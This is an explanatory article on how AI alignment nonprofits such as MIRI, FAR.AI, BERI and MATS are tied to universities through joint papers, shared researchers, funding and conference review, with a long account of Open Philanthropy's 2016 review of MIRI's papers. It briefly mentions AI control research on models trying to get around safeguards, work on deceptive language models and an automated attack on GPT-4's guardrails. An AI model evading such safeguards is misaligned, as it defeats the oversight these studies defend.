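# Joint papers and shared researchers between AI alignment nonprofits and universities

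## Alignment nonprofits, university groups and the ways they are tied

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Its researchers work at AI companies, universities, and independent nonprofits dedicated to it. The nonprofits and universities overlap a good deal. Their researchers write papers together, students move between them, and some people hold posts at both.

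An alignment nonprofit is a charity that does alignment research and is not part of a university or company. A university group is a laboratory or centre that legally belongs to a university. The two are easy to confuse, partly because many of them are in Berkeley, California.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Berkeley nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. MIRI says that its researchers concentrated on foundational mathematics from 2013 to 2018, and that much of its effort since 2023 has gone into warning the public and policymakers. Redwood Research, another Berkeley nonprofit, works mainly on AI control, the study of safeguards meant to hold even when a model is trying to get around them. FAR.AI began in July 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research. Owain Evans, who studies deception and self-awareness in language models, directs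 Truthful AI. His profile at MATS, a training program where he mentors, describes Truthful AI as an independent nonprofit.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is part of the University of California, Berkeley. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded it in 2016, and *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) places it inside the university's AI research laboratory. CHAI relies on gifts from private donors, much as the nonprofits do, so funding does not show whether a group is a nonprofit or part of a university. Location does not show this either, since Evans calls Truthful AI a "research group in Berkeley", meaning the city rather than the university. Other university groups have included the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024, and David Krueger's former laboratory at Cambridge.

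### What each side offers the other

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points to money, speed and freedom as the reasons so much safety research ended up outside universities. (The article discloses that the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI, is the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving, which also pays for a large part of this research.) Until recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", in the words of Krueger, who is now at the University of Montreal. Federal agencies had little interest in funding it. Donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, were willing to fund it and could pay for new organizations directly.

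Money also limits what a laboratory can attempt. Training a leading model in 2025 took hundreds of millions of dollars and more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI systems. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science has no structure to support that. Nonprofits don't either. Coefficient Giving's grants in this area since January 2024 came to a little over $205 million, spread over nonprofits, universities and individuals, and that would at best have covered one such model. But a nonprofit can hire engineers and take on medium-sized projects. In *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), the staff wrote that they pick research agendas (sets of problems and methods pursued over several years) that are too large for an individual academic and outside the interests of companies.

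Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, complained to Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, pointed out that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend time writing. In their freedom to publish, nonprofits differ more from companies than from universities. OpenAI and DeepMind, for example, tightened their control over staff publications from about 2022, and one former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications. University researchers have no such overseers, but they have less computing power and lower pay.

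Universities have many students interested in safety now that the subject has become popular. They also have standing, because peer review and years of training, though slow, earn scientists public trust. Peer review also brings in outside critics, whom a group of researchers may need more than most if they mostly know one another. University researchers usually know how to write a paper that reviewers will accept, a skill that is scarcer at nonprofits than one might expect.

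In 2022, Krueger urged safety researchers outside academia to publish at machine learning conferences. *Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023) reduces their answers to three: they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were all too busy and did not want to. Krueger called the post a "brief, stylized recounting" of a few conversations, so it is an anecdote from someone with a view on the matter and doesn't show how common each answer was. Still, it suggests that a university co-author might supply the missing skill and perhaps some of the motivation, because students and junior professors need publications to get jobs. Researchers who feel they already know everyone worth talking to are unlikely to look for such a co-author.

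One commenter on the post disagreed that publishing was worth the trouble, arguing that for some projects, getting results into a conference would at least halve the amount of real research. The commenter also expected academics with safety concerns, such as those at CHAI, to spread the good ideas anyway. Another replied that publication mostly benefits other people, so researchers who consider only their own interests will publish too little. Krueger had also suggested, more cynically, that researchers might avoid publishing to keep competitors out of their topic. Commenters found this implausible because anyone can read a forum post for free.

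### The forms a tie can take

The most visible tie is the joint paper, whose authors' affiliations include at least one alignment nonprofit and at least one university. Such a paper usually involves someone who belongs to both kinds of institution. According to *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research*, when FAR.AI started, two of its four leaders (Gleave and Scott Emmons) were doctoral candidates at UC Berkeley, a third (Claudia Shi) was a doctoral candidate at Columbia, and the fourth (Ethan Perez) had just finished a doctorate at New York University. A nonprofit with such leaders is legally independent, but its working habits came from graduate school. Doctoral students also work with nonprofits they do not run. For example, Russell's list of work by CHAI's students for 2022–23 includes a working paper by Lawrence Chan with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research.

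A founder can keep a university affiliation for years. Evans earned a doctorate at MIT, worked at Oxford, and now directs Truthful AI while remaining an affiliate of CHAI. A multiply affiliated researcher is anyone who has published under more than one institution, whether at the same time or in turn. Such researchers make it hard to separate a nonprofit's work from a university's. Professors can also advise a nonprofit without joining it, as UC Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt did part-time for Redwood Research in its early years.

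Nonprofits also help universities. FAR.AI originally planned to lend out research engineers for free, and it began with trial collaborations with Krueger's lab at Cambridge and Steinhardt's at Berkeley. Its founders called this "a technical team as a service", in contrast to the "operations as a service" of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that handles hiring for university groups. They also wrote, in *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research*, that if demand exceeded what their staff could handle, they would favour the agendas they thought most promising. Lending engineers could therefore also let FAR.AI influence which research gets done.

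The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, has similarly given university researchers free use of 256 A100 GPUs. That is a large cluster for an academic laboratory, but only about 0.25% of the number of chips used for a leading model in 2025. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* lists sixteen professors among the beneficiaries, including two at Berkeley, two at Stanford and one at Cambridge. The resulting papers cover topics from an automated attack on GPT-4's safety guardrails to the detection of Android malware, which suggests that CAIS interpreted "safety" fairly broadly. New outside applicants later needed a safety research grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder.

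Much of this help does not appear in author lists. FAR.AI promised its communications specialists either co-authorship or an acknowledgement, as appropriate, so similar work could lead to a joint paper in one case and one credited only to the university in another. A count of joint papers will therefore miss many ties, including almost all gifts of computing.

### From preprint to conference

Most machine learning papers first appear as preprints, which their authors post publicly, usually on the repository arXiv, before peer review or without it. Readers therefore often see a paper long before any reviewer has approved it. The field's three main conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, play the role that journals play in other sciences. Gleave told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter already.

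For the 2027 edition of ICLR, authors must register an abstract on the website OpenReview by 11 September 2026 and upload the full paper five days later. They cannot add anyone to the author list after the abstract deadline. Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers cannot see each other's names, and the paper must not include any. Reviews come out on 29 October. The authors then have two weeks to answer and revise, the reviewers and the area chair (a senior researcher who oversees them) confer in private, and decisions follow on 9 December. OpenReview then attaches the authors' names to every submission, including the rejected ones, which helps anyone who wants to compare accepted and rejected papers.

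Anonymous review only partly hides who wrote a paper. ICLR allows authors to keep a signed preprint online throughout the review, and NeurIPS (2026) supplies a "preprint" layout for non-anonymous versions. A reviewer who has seen the preprint may know who wrote the paper and whether a university was involved. In the 2026 round of ICLR, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the identities of authors and reviewers for a large part of the submissions. The organizers reset the scores to their values from before the authors' replies and brought in new area chairs, according to *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026).

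In that round, ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions and accepted 5,355, an official acceptance rate of 27.4%. But authors withdrew 5,042 papers, and the rate among papers that reached a decision was about 39%. How a nonprofit's success rate compares depends on which of these two rates is used.

Affiliations matter in peer review even when reviewers cannot see them. NeurIPS requires authors to list every affiliation from the past three years in a public profile, including part-time consulting, and hides each submission from reviewers who share an affiliation with any of its authors. An author with posts at a nonprofit and at Berkeley thus rules out reviewers from both. After acceptance, authors add their names and institutions to the final version. A researcher who did the work as a student and has since moved to a nonprofit may list the university, the nonprofit, or both. Databases that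 count papers by institution, such as OpenAlex, depend heavily on these listed affiliations.

### Three questions and a difficulty

University co-authors may have made a nonprofit's paper more likely to be accepted at a conference, or increased the number of citations it later received. They may also have shifted credit for the work toward the universities. Russell, for instance, described a successful attack on superhuman Go programs as "CHAI research", while *What’s New at FAR.AI* presents the same project as FAR.AI's. Ties between the nonprofits and universities may also have determined which of the nonprofits' agendas academics took up, and so which topics gained academic legitimacy, meaning that they were treated as normal research, with peer-reviewed papers, outside citations, and students and faculty working on them.

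All three questions are hard to answer because professors have little time and choose which projects to join, and they may well choose the better ones. Suppose a nonprofit has ten drafts. Five are strong and have a 50% chance of acceptance whoever signs them, and five are weak and have a 10% chance. If professors join four of the strong drafts and one of the weak, the joint papers will have an average acceptance rate of 42% and the others 18%, even though the professors didn't change any draft's chance of acceptance. Statisticians call this a selection effect, a difference between two groups that comes from how people chose them.

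Real figures have the same weakness. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* reports that about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author on the conference's roster of reviewers. The organizers rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers that did have such an author. This doesn't show that an experienced co-author doubles a paper's chances, because the organizers also noted that many papers in the group were plainly low-quality or AI-generated, and adding a co-author would not have got those accepted. Under the 2027 rules, authors qualify as reviewers by having published at a recognised venue, whether or not they hold a university post, so Gleave or Evans would qualify as easily as a professor.

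This last point makes the comparison even harder, because a paper with only nonprofit affiliations may come from people trained at a university. A university's name on a paper also doesn't prove that anyone there did much of the work. Under ICLR's 2027 rules, an author may submit only one paper on which nobody qualifies as a reviewer, and the organizers conceded that this gives qualified researchers a reason to peddle "gift authorships" on papers to which they contributed nothing. A fair test would compare pairs of nonprofit projects that were equally good at the outset, where only one project in each pair gained a university co-author. No study has directly compared nonprofit papers with and without university co-authors, even without such matching.

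## Two nonprofits that link researchers to universities: BERI and MATS

Two nonprofits, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and MATS, do a lot to connect AI safety researchers with universities, but a paper may not list either as an affiliation. BERI hires staff and buys equipment for university groups. MATS is a fellowship program that pairs people fairly new to the field with mentors from other organizations.

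### How BERI works

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is independent of UC Berkeley and helps researchers who work on existential risks, meaning dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. It doesn't do research itself, so it is not an alignment nonprofit in the way that MIRI or Redwood Research is. Its main client is CHAI. According to the entry *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017 and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Critch took leave from MIRI to help launch both CHAI and BERI, then became CHAI's first research scientist in March 2018.

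Academic institutions often find it hard to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help, as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) explained in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, its notice of a 2017 grant to BERI. In its proposal for that grant, BERI described two early cases in which it provided such help. CHAI was arranging its first conference on short notice and outside working hours, when Berkeley's staff were unavailable, so BERI hired an event coordinator. Smitha Milli, who was about to start a doctorate at Berkeley, had been managing CHAI's website until BERI lent the group a web developer, who usually made changes the same day.

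Because BERI was small, it could move quickly and try out several contractors on short projects, typically for two months, before committing to one. Its services have since become more varied. Its 2023 call for applicants, *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*, offered academics free help with buying equipment, software and food, an Uber account for travel, and the hiring of experts for research support.

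BERI had 14 university collaborations in January 2022. Two years later it was working with 37 university groups, and its full-time core staff had just grown from one person to two, according to *BERI's 2024 goals and predictions*. By 2026 it counted more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries, though that count may include collaborators outside universities, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Its grants exceeded $8.26 million in 2025 alone, while it put all its administrative and operational support from 2017 to mid-2023 at just over $6 million.

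The effect of this help on what universities produce is harder to measure. In January 2022, BERI surveyed 58 people it had worked with, and 28 replied. On average, they estimated that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54% would have happened more slowly or with more effort. These effects are large, but they are guesses by people who were getting free help. More than half of the recipients did not reply, and BERI had mainly picked people it had helped recently. The averages also give every respondent equal weight, regardless of how many projects they had. The projects were not necessarily papers, and one respondent mainly valued BERI's help in setting up an organization.

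### The machine learning engineers at CHAI

In a 2017 proposal, BERI requested money to hire engineers and other staff to work with CHAI, initially on software for an AI virtual assistant. The first role listed was a machine learning engineer, who would prepare CHAI's software for public release, reproduce existing results in a form that CHAI could use, write working versions of theoretical algorithms, and measure which algorithms performed better.

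Many of these tasks matter to a research project but do little for a young academic who needs publications. BERI expected them to appeal more to contractors who wanted jobs in industry, where employers value finished products. Engineers who want such jobs also have less reason than doctoral students to push for authorship.

In July 2017, Open Philanthropy gave BERI the full $403,890 it had requested. Over a year and a half, BERI planned to spend $162,490 on its own core operations and $241,400 on contractors for CHAI. The planned contractors included engineers, an event coordinator, a typesetter and an illustrator.

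BERI could use a second grant, of $250,000, only to hire machine learning research engineers, temporarily or permanently. Good Ventures, the foundation that has supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, dates the grant to January 2019. Open Philanthropy had concluded from conversations with professors and students that CHAI "could make more progress with more engineering support". This is plausible, but the conversations are weak evidence for it, since few professors would turn down free engineers. The grant notice does not name any result that CHAI had failed to get for lack of engineers.

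A third grant, of $705,000 over two years, followed in November 2019. Good Ventures says it paid for one year of machine learning researchers hired by BERI and two years of support for CHAI. The three grants total almost $1.36 million, but it is unclear how much of that went to the engineers because two of the grants also paid for other things.

Open Philanthropy continued to support CHAI through BERI in later years. One grant provided $1,126,160 for a computing cluster and a part-time administrator to help manage it. Another provided $500,000 over two years for CHAI interns' stipends, software and computing. These interns work at a university group with nonprofit funding, and would probably list CHAI or Berkeley as their affiliation.

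An outsider would struggle to trace BERI's help in CHAI's papers. In 2017, BERI planned to record the requests it received, its reasons for accepting or refusing them, and its contractors' hours, but to share these records only with funders, in confidence. Neither the proposal nor the 2023 call for applicants mentions authorship or acknowledgement as a condition of help. If a BERI engineer gets only a line of thanks or no mention, the paper will look like the work of Berkeley alone.

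### How MATS works

BERI also supported MATS from the beginning, together with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a group at Stanford University. MATS started as a two-month program in which students researched alignment problems under a mentor. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $195,000 for the first program, $1,008,127 in three grants for the second cohort, $2,047,268 for the third and $428,942 for the fourth. In November 2023 it gave another $2,641,368. By then, according to Good Ventures, BERI's partner was a nonprofit called AI Safety Support rather than the Stanford group. Altogether, about $6.3 million for MATS passed through BERI, more than four times the total of the three early grants for CHAI.

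MATS originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. The program has grown along with its funding. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports 63 fellows and 20 mentors, while a cohort now has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Roughly 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, so about one in eighteen got an offer.

For the cohort that starts in January 2027, applicants first submit a general application to MATS, which includes a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who pass go through further evaluation, and applicants for empirical research also take one or two standardized assessments of their research taste and technical skills. Applicants then choose among "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors interview and rank the applicants they like, applicants rank the streams, and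 MATS uses both rankings to match them. Fellows receive a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 worth of computing, and free housing and food.

MATS applicants choose a stream, so they mostly join an agenda that a mentor has already set, whereas BERI sends its staff to help with whatever a university group is already doing. Some MATS mentors come from universities, but the current application page also lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center among the mentors' employers. A doctoral student who joins a stream may therefore take a nonprofit's or company's agenda back to a university.

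### What MATS reports about its results

MATS says its program has produced more than 215 research publications over four years, with more than 17,000 citations. Their h-index is 59, meaning that 59 of them have at least 59 citations each, according to MATS. It also says that 75% of those who finished the program before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. In a June 2026 advertisement on the mailing list DMANET (2026), MATS said more than 500 researchers had taken part.

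The June advertisement gave lower totals: more than 200 papers and 12,300 citations. The reported citation count rose by nearly 40% in a few months, while the number of papers hardly changed. Some of the increase may be real, but MATS may also have replaced an old figure or changed how it counts. The university or company that employs a co-author can claim the same citations, so the total does not measure what MATS alone contributed.

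Not every fellow publishes, and MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* finds large differences between cohorts. In cohort 6.1, 31 of the 33 fellows had published at least once, and the median fellow had three papers. In cohort 9.0, only 12 of 87 had published. MATS warns against reading this as a decline, because fellows in cohort 9.0 had had about six months to publish and those in cohort 6.1 about two years.

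In the same analysis, MATS tested whether a person's application can predict later publication. For the two most recent cohorts covered, the best single predictor was a score for the applicant's existing publication record. This suggests a selection effect, since people who have already published are more likely to publish again, with or without a fellowship. The samples were small, and MATS tested its predictions on the same people whose data it had used to make them, so the true predictive power is probably lower than reported. Even so, the alumni's output partly reflects whom MATS admits. The analysis also counts work published after the program, when a fellow may have moved to a new employer or back to a university.

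### Which institutions a database records

Fellowships also make it harder to count papers by institution. *What holds AI safety together?*, a post by social science doctoral students at Columbia, found that universities were the most central institutions in a network of co-authors drawn from 200 AI safety papers. One commenter thought the sample was too small, since MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers. The commenter also had the impression that nonprofit fellowships, whose mentors come from other institutions, produce much of the field's research, and that this might help explain why universities looked so central.

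The students agreed that the result might be an artifact. They noted that fellows might list their graduate programs as their affiliation and that mentors come from both academia and industry. They said this could create a "coding ambiguity", in which a database credits a university with work done close to industry. They promised to check how common this was and to look for a way to show how many researchers with several affiliations were mentors or had other ties to fellowships.

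The commenter had raised two problems that need different remedies. If the sample leaves out too many fellowship papers, the students can add them, which the commenter expected to bring the total to 400 or 500. But if the affiliations on those papers are misleading, adding more of them will not help and could make universities look even more central. Borrowed mentors make universities look central only when they are academics, since a mentor from Anthropic adds a company to the record. The fellows' own affiliations may matter more, because 48% of MATS's fellows in the winter of 2023–24 were studying for a bachelor's degree, master's degree or doctorate and so had a university they could list.

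An invented example shows how much depends on the title page. Suppose a doctoral student at Cambridge joins MATS, works with a mentor at Redwood Research, and publishes a paper with that mentor as the only co-author. The mentor lists Redwood Research. If a database gives each author half the credit, and divides an author's half equally among the institutions that the author lists, the record could take any of these forms:

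| The student lists | Institutions in the database | Cambridge's share of the credit | How the paper looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Cambridge, Redwood Research | One half | A joint paper by a university and a nonprofit |
| MATS | MATS, Redwood Research | None | A paper by nonprofits alone |
| Cambridge and MATS | Cambridge, MATS, Redwood Research | One quarter | A joint paper by a university and two nonprofits |

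The research is identical in all three cases. In the first, the record is accurate because the student belongs to Cambridge and may have learned to do research there. But it is possible that nobody else at Cambridge read the paper, so this case is not evidence that a professor's involvement helps.

Listed affiliations can also cause the opposite error, hiding a nonprofit's role. If the mentor is a Cambridge professor and the student lists only Cambridge, the paper will look like ordinary university research, even though a nonprofit matched them and paid the student's stipend. If the mentor works at Anthropic instead, the database will show a university and a company but no nonprofit.

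The acknowledgements may fill some of these gaps. The student might thank MATS there for its funding, and perhaps also an engineer hired through BERI who rewrote the code. A reader could then work out roughly who helped, but a database that relies on affiliations would miss this help.

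## MIRI and its academic co-authors

MIRI does its own research, whereas BERI and MATS help other people do theirs. Between 2015 and 2020, MIRI published several papers with people who held university posts. In 2016 a funder also asked academics to judge some of MIRI's results, which provides better evidence of their quality than a list of publications.

Through its main programme at the time, Agent Foundations, MIRI tried to work out mathematically how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions, ignoring at first how much computing power that would take. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2016), described the method as imagining the design of a safe AI system on a computer the size of Jupiter, and looking for obstacles that nobody could overcome even then. Soares thought engineers would struggle to make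 a very capable system safe unless they understood the principles by which it reasoned. He saw logic as the main mathematical tool for studying those principles, but did not expect anyone to build advanced AI out of formal logic.

### How a system can trust its own reasoning

One of these obstacles concerns software that rewrites itself. A reviewer quoted in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) mentions an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace its own code. Suppose it installs a new version only after proving that the new version will leave the file alone. The new version will also act on proofs, including proofs about its own replacement. The old version cannot check all of these in advance, so it needs a general rule that whatever the new version proves is true.

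In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logical system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Such a system therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs are reliable, because it could then conclude that it will never prove a falsehood such as 0 = 1. As a result, the old version can prove that its successor's reasoning is reliable only if the successor reasons in a weaker system, and that successor can do the same only for a system weaker still.

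*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) offers a partial way around this. The two worked in HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs in higher-order logic (HOL) step by step. They used a copy of the logic inside itself and showed that any statement provable in the inner copy is also true outside it. An earlier theorem had established that anything provable in the inner logic is true in every model of it, meaning every interpretation of its symbols that satisfies its axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar then built a model in which inner statements mean the same as their outer counterparts, so a statement with an inner proof is true in that model and therefore true outside.

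Gödel's theorem still makes it necessary to assume that a certain enormous set exists, one whose size set theorists call an inaccessible cardinal. One such assumption is enough for one round of trust. For repeated rounds, Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a technique called model polymorphism, which uses many of these cardinals. According to Open Philanthropy's external reviewer, if *n* of them are enough to prove a statement inside, then the statement is true outside as long as *n* + 1 exist. A system that starts with ten could approve a successor that relies on nine, which could approve one that relies on eight, so the starting assumption limits how many successors there can be.

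The title page lists Benja Fallenstein at MIRI and Ramana Kumar at the University of Cambridge's Computer Laboratory, which makes this a joint paper. But *New paper* (2015), the announcement on MIRI's website, described Kumar as a MIRI research associate and did not mention Cambridge. The project drew on an earlier theorem that Kumar had worked out with three other researchers and on Fallenstein's idea of model polymorphism.

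### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI of $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It had trouble judging MIRI's research because the work often fell outside any academic subfield and few people were clearly qualified to assess it. So it asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and set up a review.

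MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five papers. One was the HOL paper, and the other four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because the money would go toward more new staff. It also wanted to avoid older papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, who was one of Open Philanthropy's advisers.

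Four technical advisers took part in the review: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written results. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from eight outside academics, seven computer science professors and one graduate student. They produced seven reviews, two for each written result except the HOL paper, for which Open Philanthropy could find only one person with the right background. The fifth result, logical induction, was still unwritten and confidential, so MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

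They concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress, and that Agent Foundations had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research they might fund. They called the second conclusion especially tentative. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the route AI has since taken. The results as a whole looked to them like one to three years of work by "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student".

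The word "unsupervised" mattered to the advisers because they thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more in the same time. This is about as close as the review came to saying that MIRI lacked something a university could supply. But the advisers' view was an impression from a discussion, and nobody compared MIRI's researchers with actual students. Open Philanthropy also listed MIRI's limited engagement with mainstream academia among its reservations. Its main worry on this point was that MIRI's staff had very little hands-on experience of machine learning. It also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid of being associated with it.

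Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It doubted its own assessment because MIRI had worked on the subject for years when few others did. It also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and wanted to pay it for the considerable time its senior staff had spent on the review. The amount was similar to what Open Philanthropy expected to offer strong academic groups, but it said this did not mean it valued MIRI's research as highly as theirs.

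### The paper that impressed the reviewers

Most reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, with the HOL paper the clear exception. Its external reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and that one of them could complete it in well under a year. The reviewer called the paper exceptionally well written and thought it was the first to demonstrate an arbitrarily deep tower of self-trust in a general-purpose logic with machine-checked proofs. However, Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on a real self-updating program, and apparently had not yet built a proof checker that could run inside the logic.

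One of the two internal advisers said the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research because they expected advanced AI to rely on rough heuristics rather than on proving theorems. The other called it a meaningful step forward and about as promising as other safety proposals.

The reviewers were most impressed by a paper with a Cambridge co-author. The Cambridge connection may explain this, and criticisms of the other papers give the idea some support. A reviewer of "Inductive Coherence", one of the logical uncertainty papers, wrote that the MIRI researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". A reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" complained that they had reinvented an existing framework with unclear notation. Soares replied that the framework differed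 in ways that mattered to MIRI, but conceded that the notation was more unusual than it needed to be, as "we aren't natives to this subfield". Kumar, the Cambridge co-author, already worked in his paper's subfield and was a major contributor to the HOL software.

But this is weak evidence that university co-authors improve papers. It comes from a single external reviewer, and a second might have been less enthusiastic. The HOL paper was also in a different subfield from the others. Its reviewer, an expert in machine-checked proof, judged whether a difficult piece of software worked, while the experts in online learning judged whether an unfamiliar problem was worth posing. The HOL paper had also already passed peer review at a theorem-proving conference, whereas the others were preprints, a rough draft and a talk.

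Selection also affects this comparison. Soares said MIRI had picked the HOL paper mainly for Kumar's contribution, so the comparison is between a specialist's chosen work and whatever newer MIRI staff had finished. Even if Kumar's skill explained the good review, that skill may have had little to do with the university, and MIRI might have got the same paper by hiring Kumar full-time.

### MIRI's forecasts and its case for staying outside academia

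Before the reviews came in, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict them. For each paper, Soares estimated the probabilities that an outside reviewer would rate it "good", "meh" or "bad", and warned that he had not thought hard about the numbers.

| Result | Soares's probability of "good" from outsiders | What the reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | Mostly unimpressed |
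| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | 8% | It added little, and one reviewer found problems in the proofs |
| "Optimal Predictors" (draft) | 25% | Very mixed |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 10% | Impressed |
| "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" | 40% or more | Open Philanthropy left it out |

MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were generally negative and said they mostly matched these predictions. That is fair for the two papers on logical uncertainty that MIRI had finished. For the HOL paper, Soares had expected most outsiders not to understand the result, and some to dismiss it as an attempt to do what Gödel had ruled out, but the reviewer understood it very well.

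This miss affects how much the negative reviews should count. MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because explaining why the problems mattered took long conversations. If that were true, bad reviews would be almost no evidence about its progress. Yet the HOL reviewer recognised good work without any such conversation. Soares recalled that the paper left out the AI motivation entirely, which may have helped, because Fallenstein and Kumar offered specialists in theorem proving a result in the field's own terms. But writing for an academic field can also obscure a paper's purpose. One of the internal advisers, who cared about safety, noted that the paper hardly discussed its connection to the subject.

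Soares's low forecast is also slight evidence against the selection effect. MIRI may have chosen the paper because of Kumar's part in it, but not because it thought this paper was the most likely to persuade professors.

MIRI worked outside universities partly because Soares thought it would have more impact on questions that did not suit the established methods of computer science. He thought some deep problems might be easy to solve but "an awkward fit for academia". When a reviewer suggested that MIRI study a known flaw in a popular learning algorithm, Soares agreed that such work was valuable but replied that machine learning researchers were already well placed to do it.

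In the comments on Soares's *MIRI update and fundraising case* (2016), Rob Bensinger, who also worked at MIRI, argued that a nonprofit can pursue work that companies, which need profit, and academics, who are under pressure to publish, lack the incentive to do. If MIRI put itself under the same pressure to publish, he said, it might as well move to a university. He valued good relations with academics but said they were not MIRI's main focus.

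This argument explains why MIRI published little, but it also makes MIRI's output hard to judge. Someone who works on problems that academics neglect will have few academic admirers, whether the reasons for the neglect are good or bad. The HOL project was an attempt to get around this difficulty. Soares said its aim was to nudge the existing program verification community toward tools that could handle self-modifying systems, and Kumar led the follow-up with money from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit. By September 2016 progress had been slow because HOL itself needed more development.

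Bensinger also objected to the choice of papers. MIRI had sent Open Philanthropy one paper written for academic readers, "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", and the review excluded it. Jan Leike, then at the Australian National University, had written it with Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein of MIRI. In the game theory problem it addresses, players who learn to predict one another need to start by giving at least a little probability, a "grain of truth", to each opponent's actual strategy. But a player who reasons perfectly about a large class of strategies tends to end up with a strategy outside that class, so the opponents give it no probability. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein constructed a large class in which this doesn't happen.

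Soares said that Open Philanthropy left the paper out because it did not meet other criteria. He did not name those criteria, but one may have been avoiding Christiano's work, since the solution builds on a tool Christiano developed with Fallenstein and Taylor. If reviewers had received the paper and rated it well, the review would have contained two successful joint papers instead of one. That pattern would have been more interesting, though a similar selection problem would have remained.

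### Lewis's criticism, logical induction and a lost bet

Gregory Lewis, who had publicly expressed disappointment in MIRI more than four years earlier, found these explanations unconvincing. In the same discussion, he called the comparison with an unsupervised student harsh, given how the papers had been selected. But he found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey had spent 100 hours on the review and both Dewey and Christiano had worked with MIRI before. If even they remained unpersuaded, he wrote, the simpler explanation was that MIRI was not doing much good research. He thought that blaming the reviewers' lack of understanding made MIRI look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

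Lewis was also puzzled that MIRI had not sent the papers that academics would like best. Soares replied that there had been a miscommunication. He said he had listed MIRI's most important results and had not expected Open Philanthropy to put much weight on reviews of those papers. In any case, MIRI had produced only ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. Soares said that in hindsight he might have replaced the two that did worst in the reviews with the grain of truth paper and one by Andrew Critch. He also blamed himself for not explaining MIRI's reasoning well to Dewey until late in the process.

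Lewis was right that the burden of proof lay with MIRI, which was spending close to $2 million a year and could not expect donors to wait indefinitely for outsiders to catch up. He suggested that MIRI turn its unusual insights into results others could recognise, such as good papers and the respect of researchers in the field. He also bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable, with the winner choosing a charity to receive the money.

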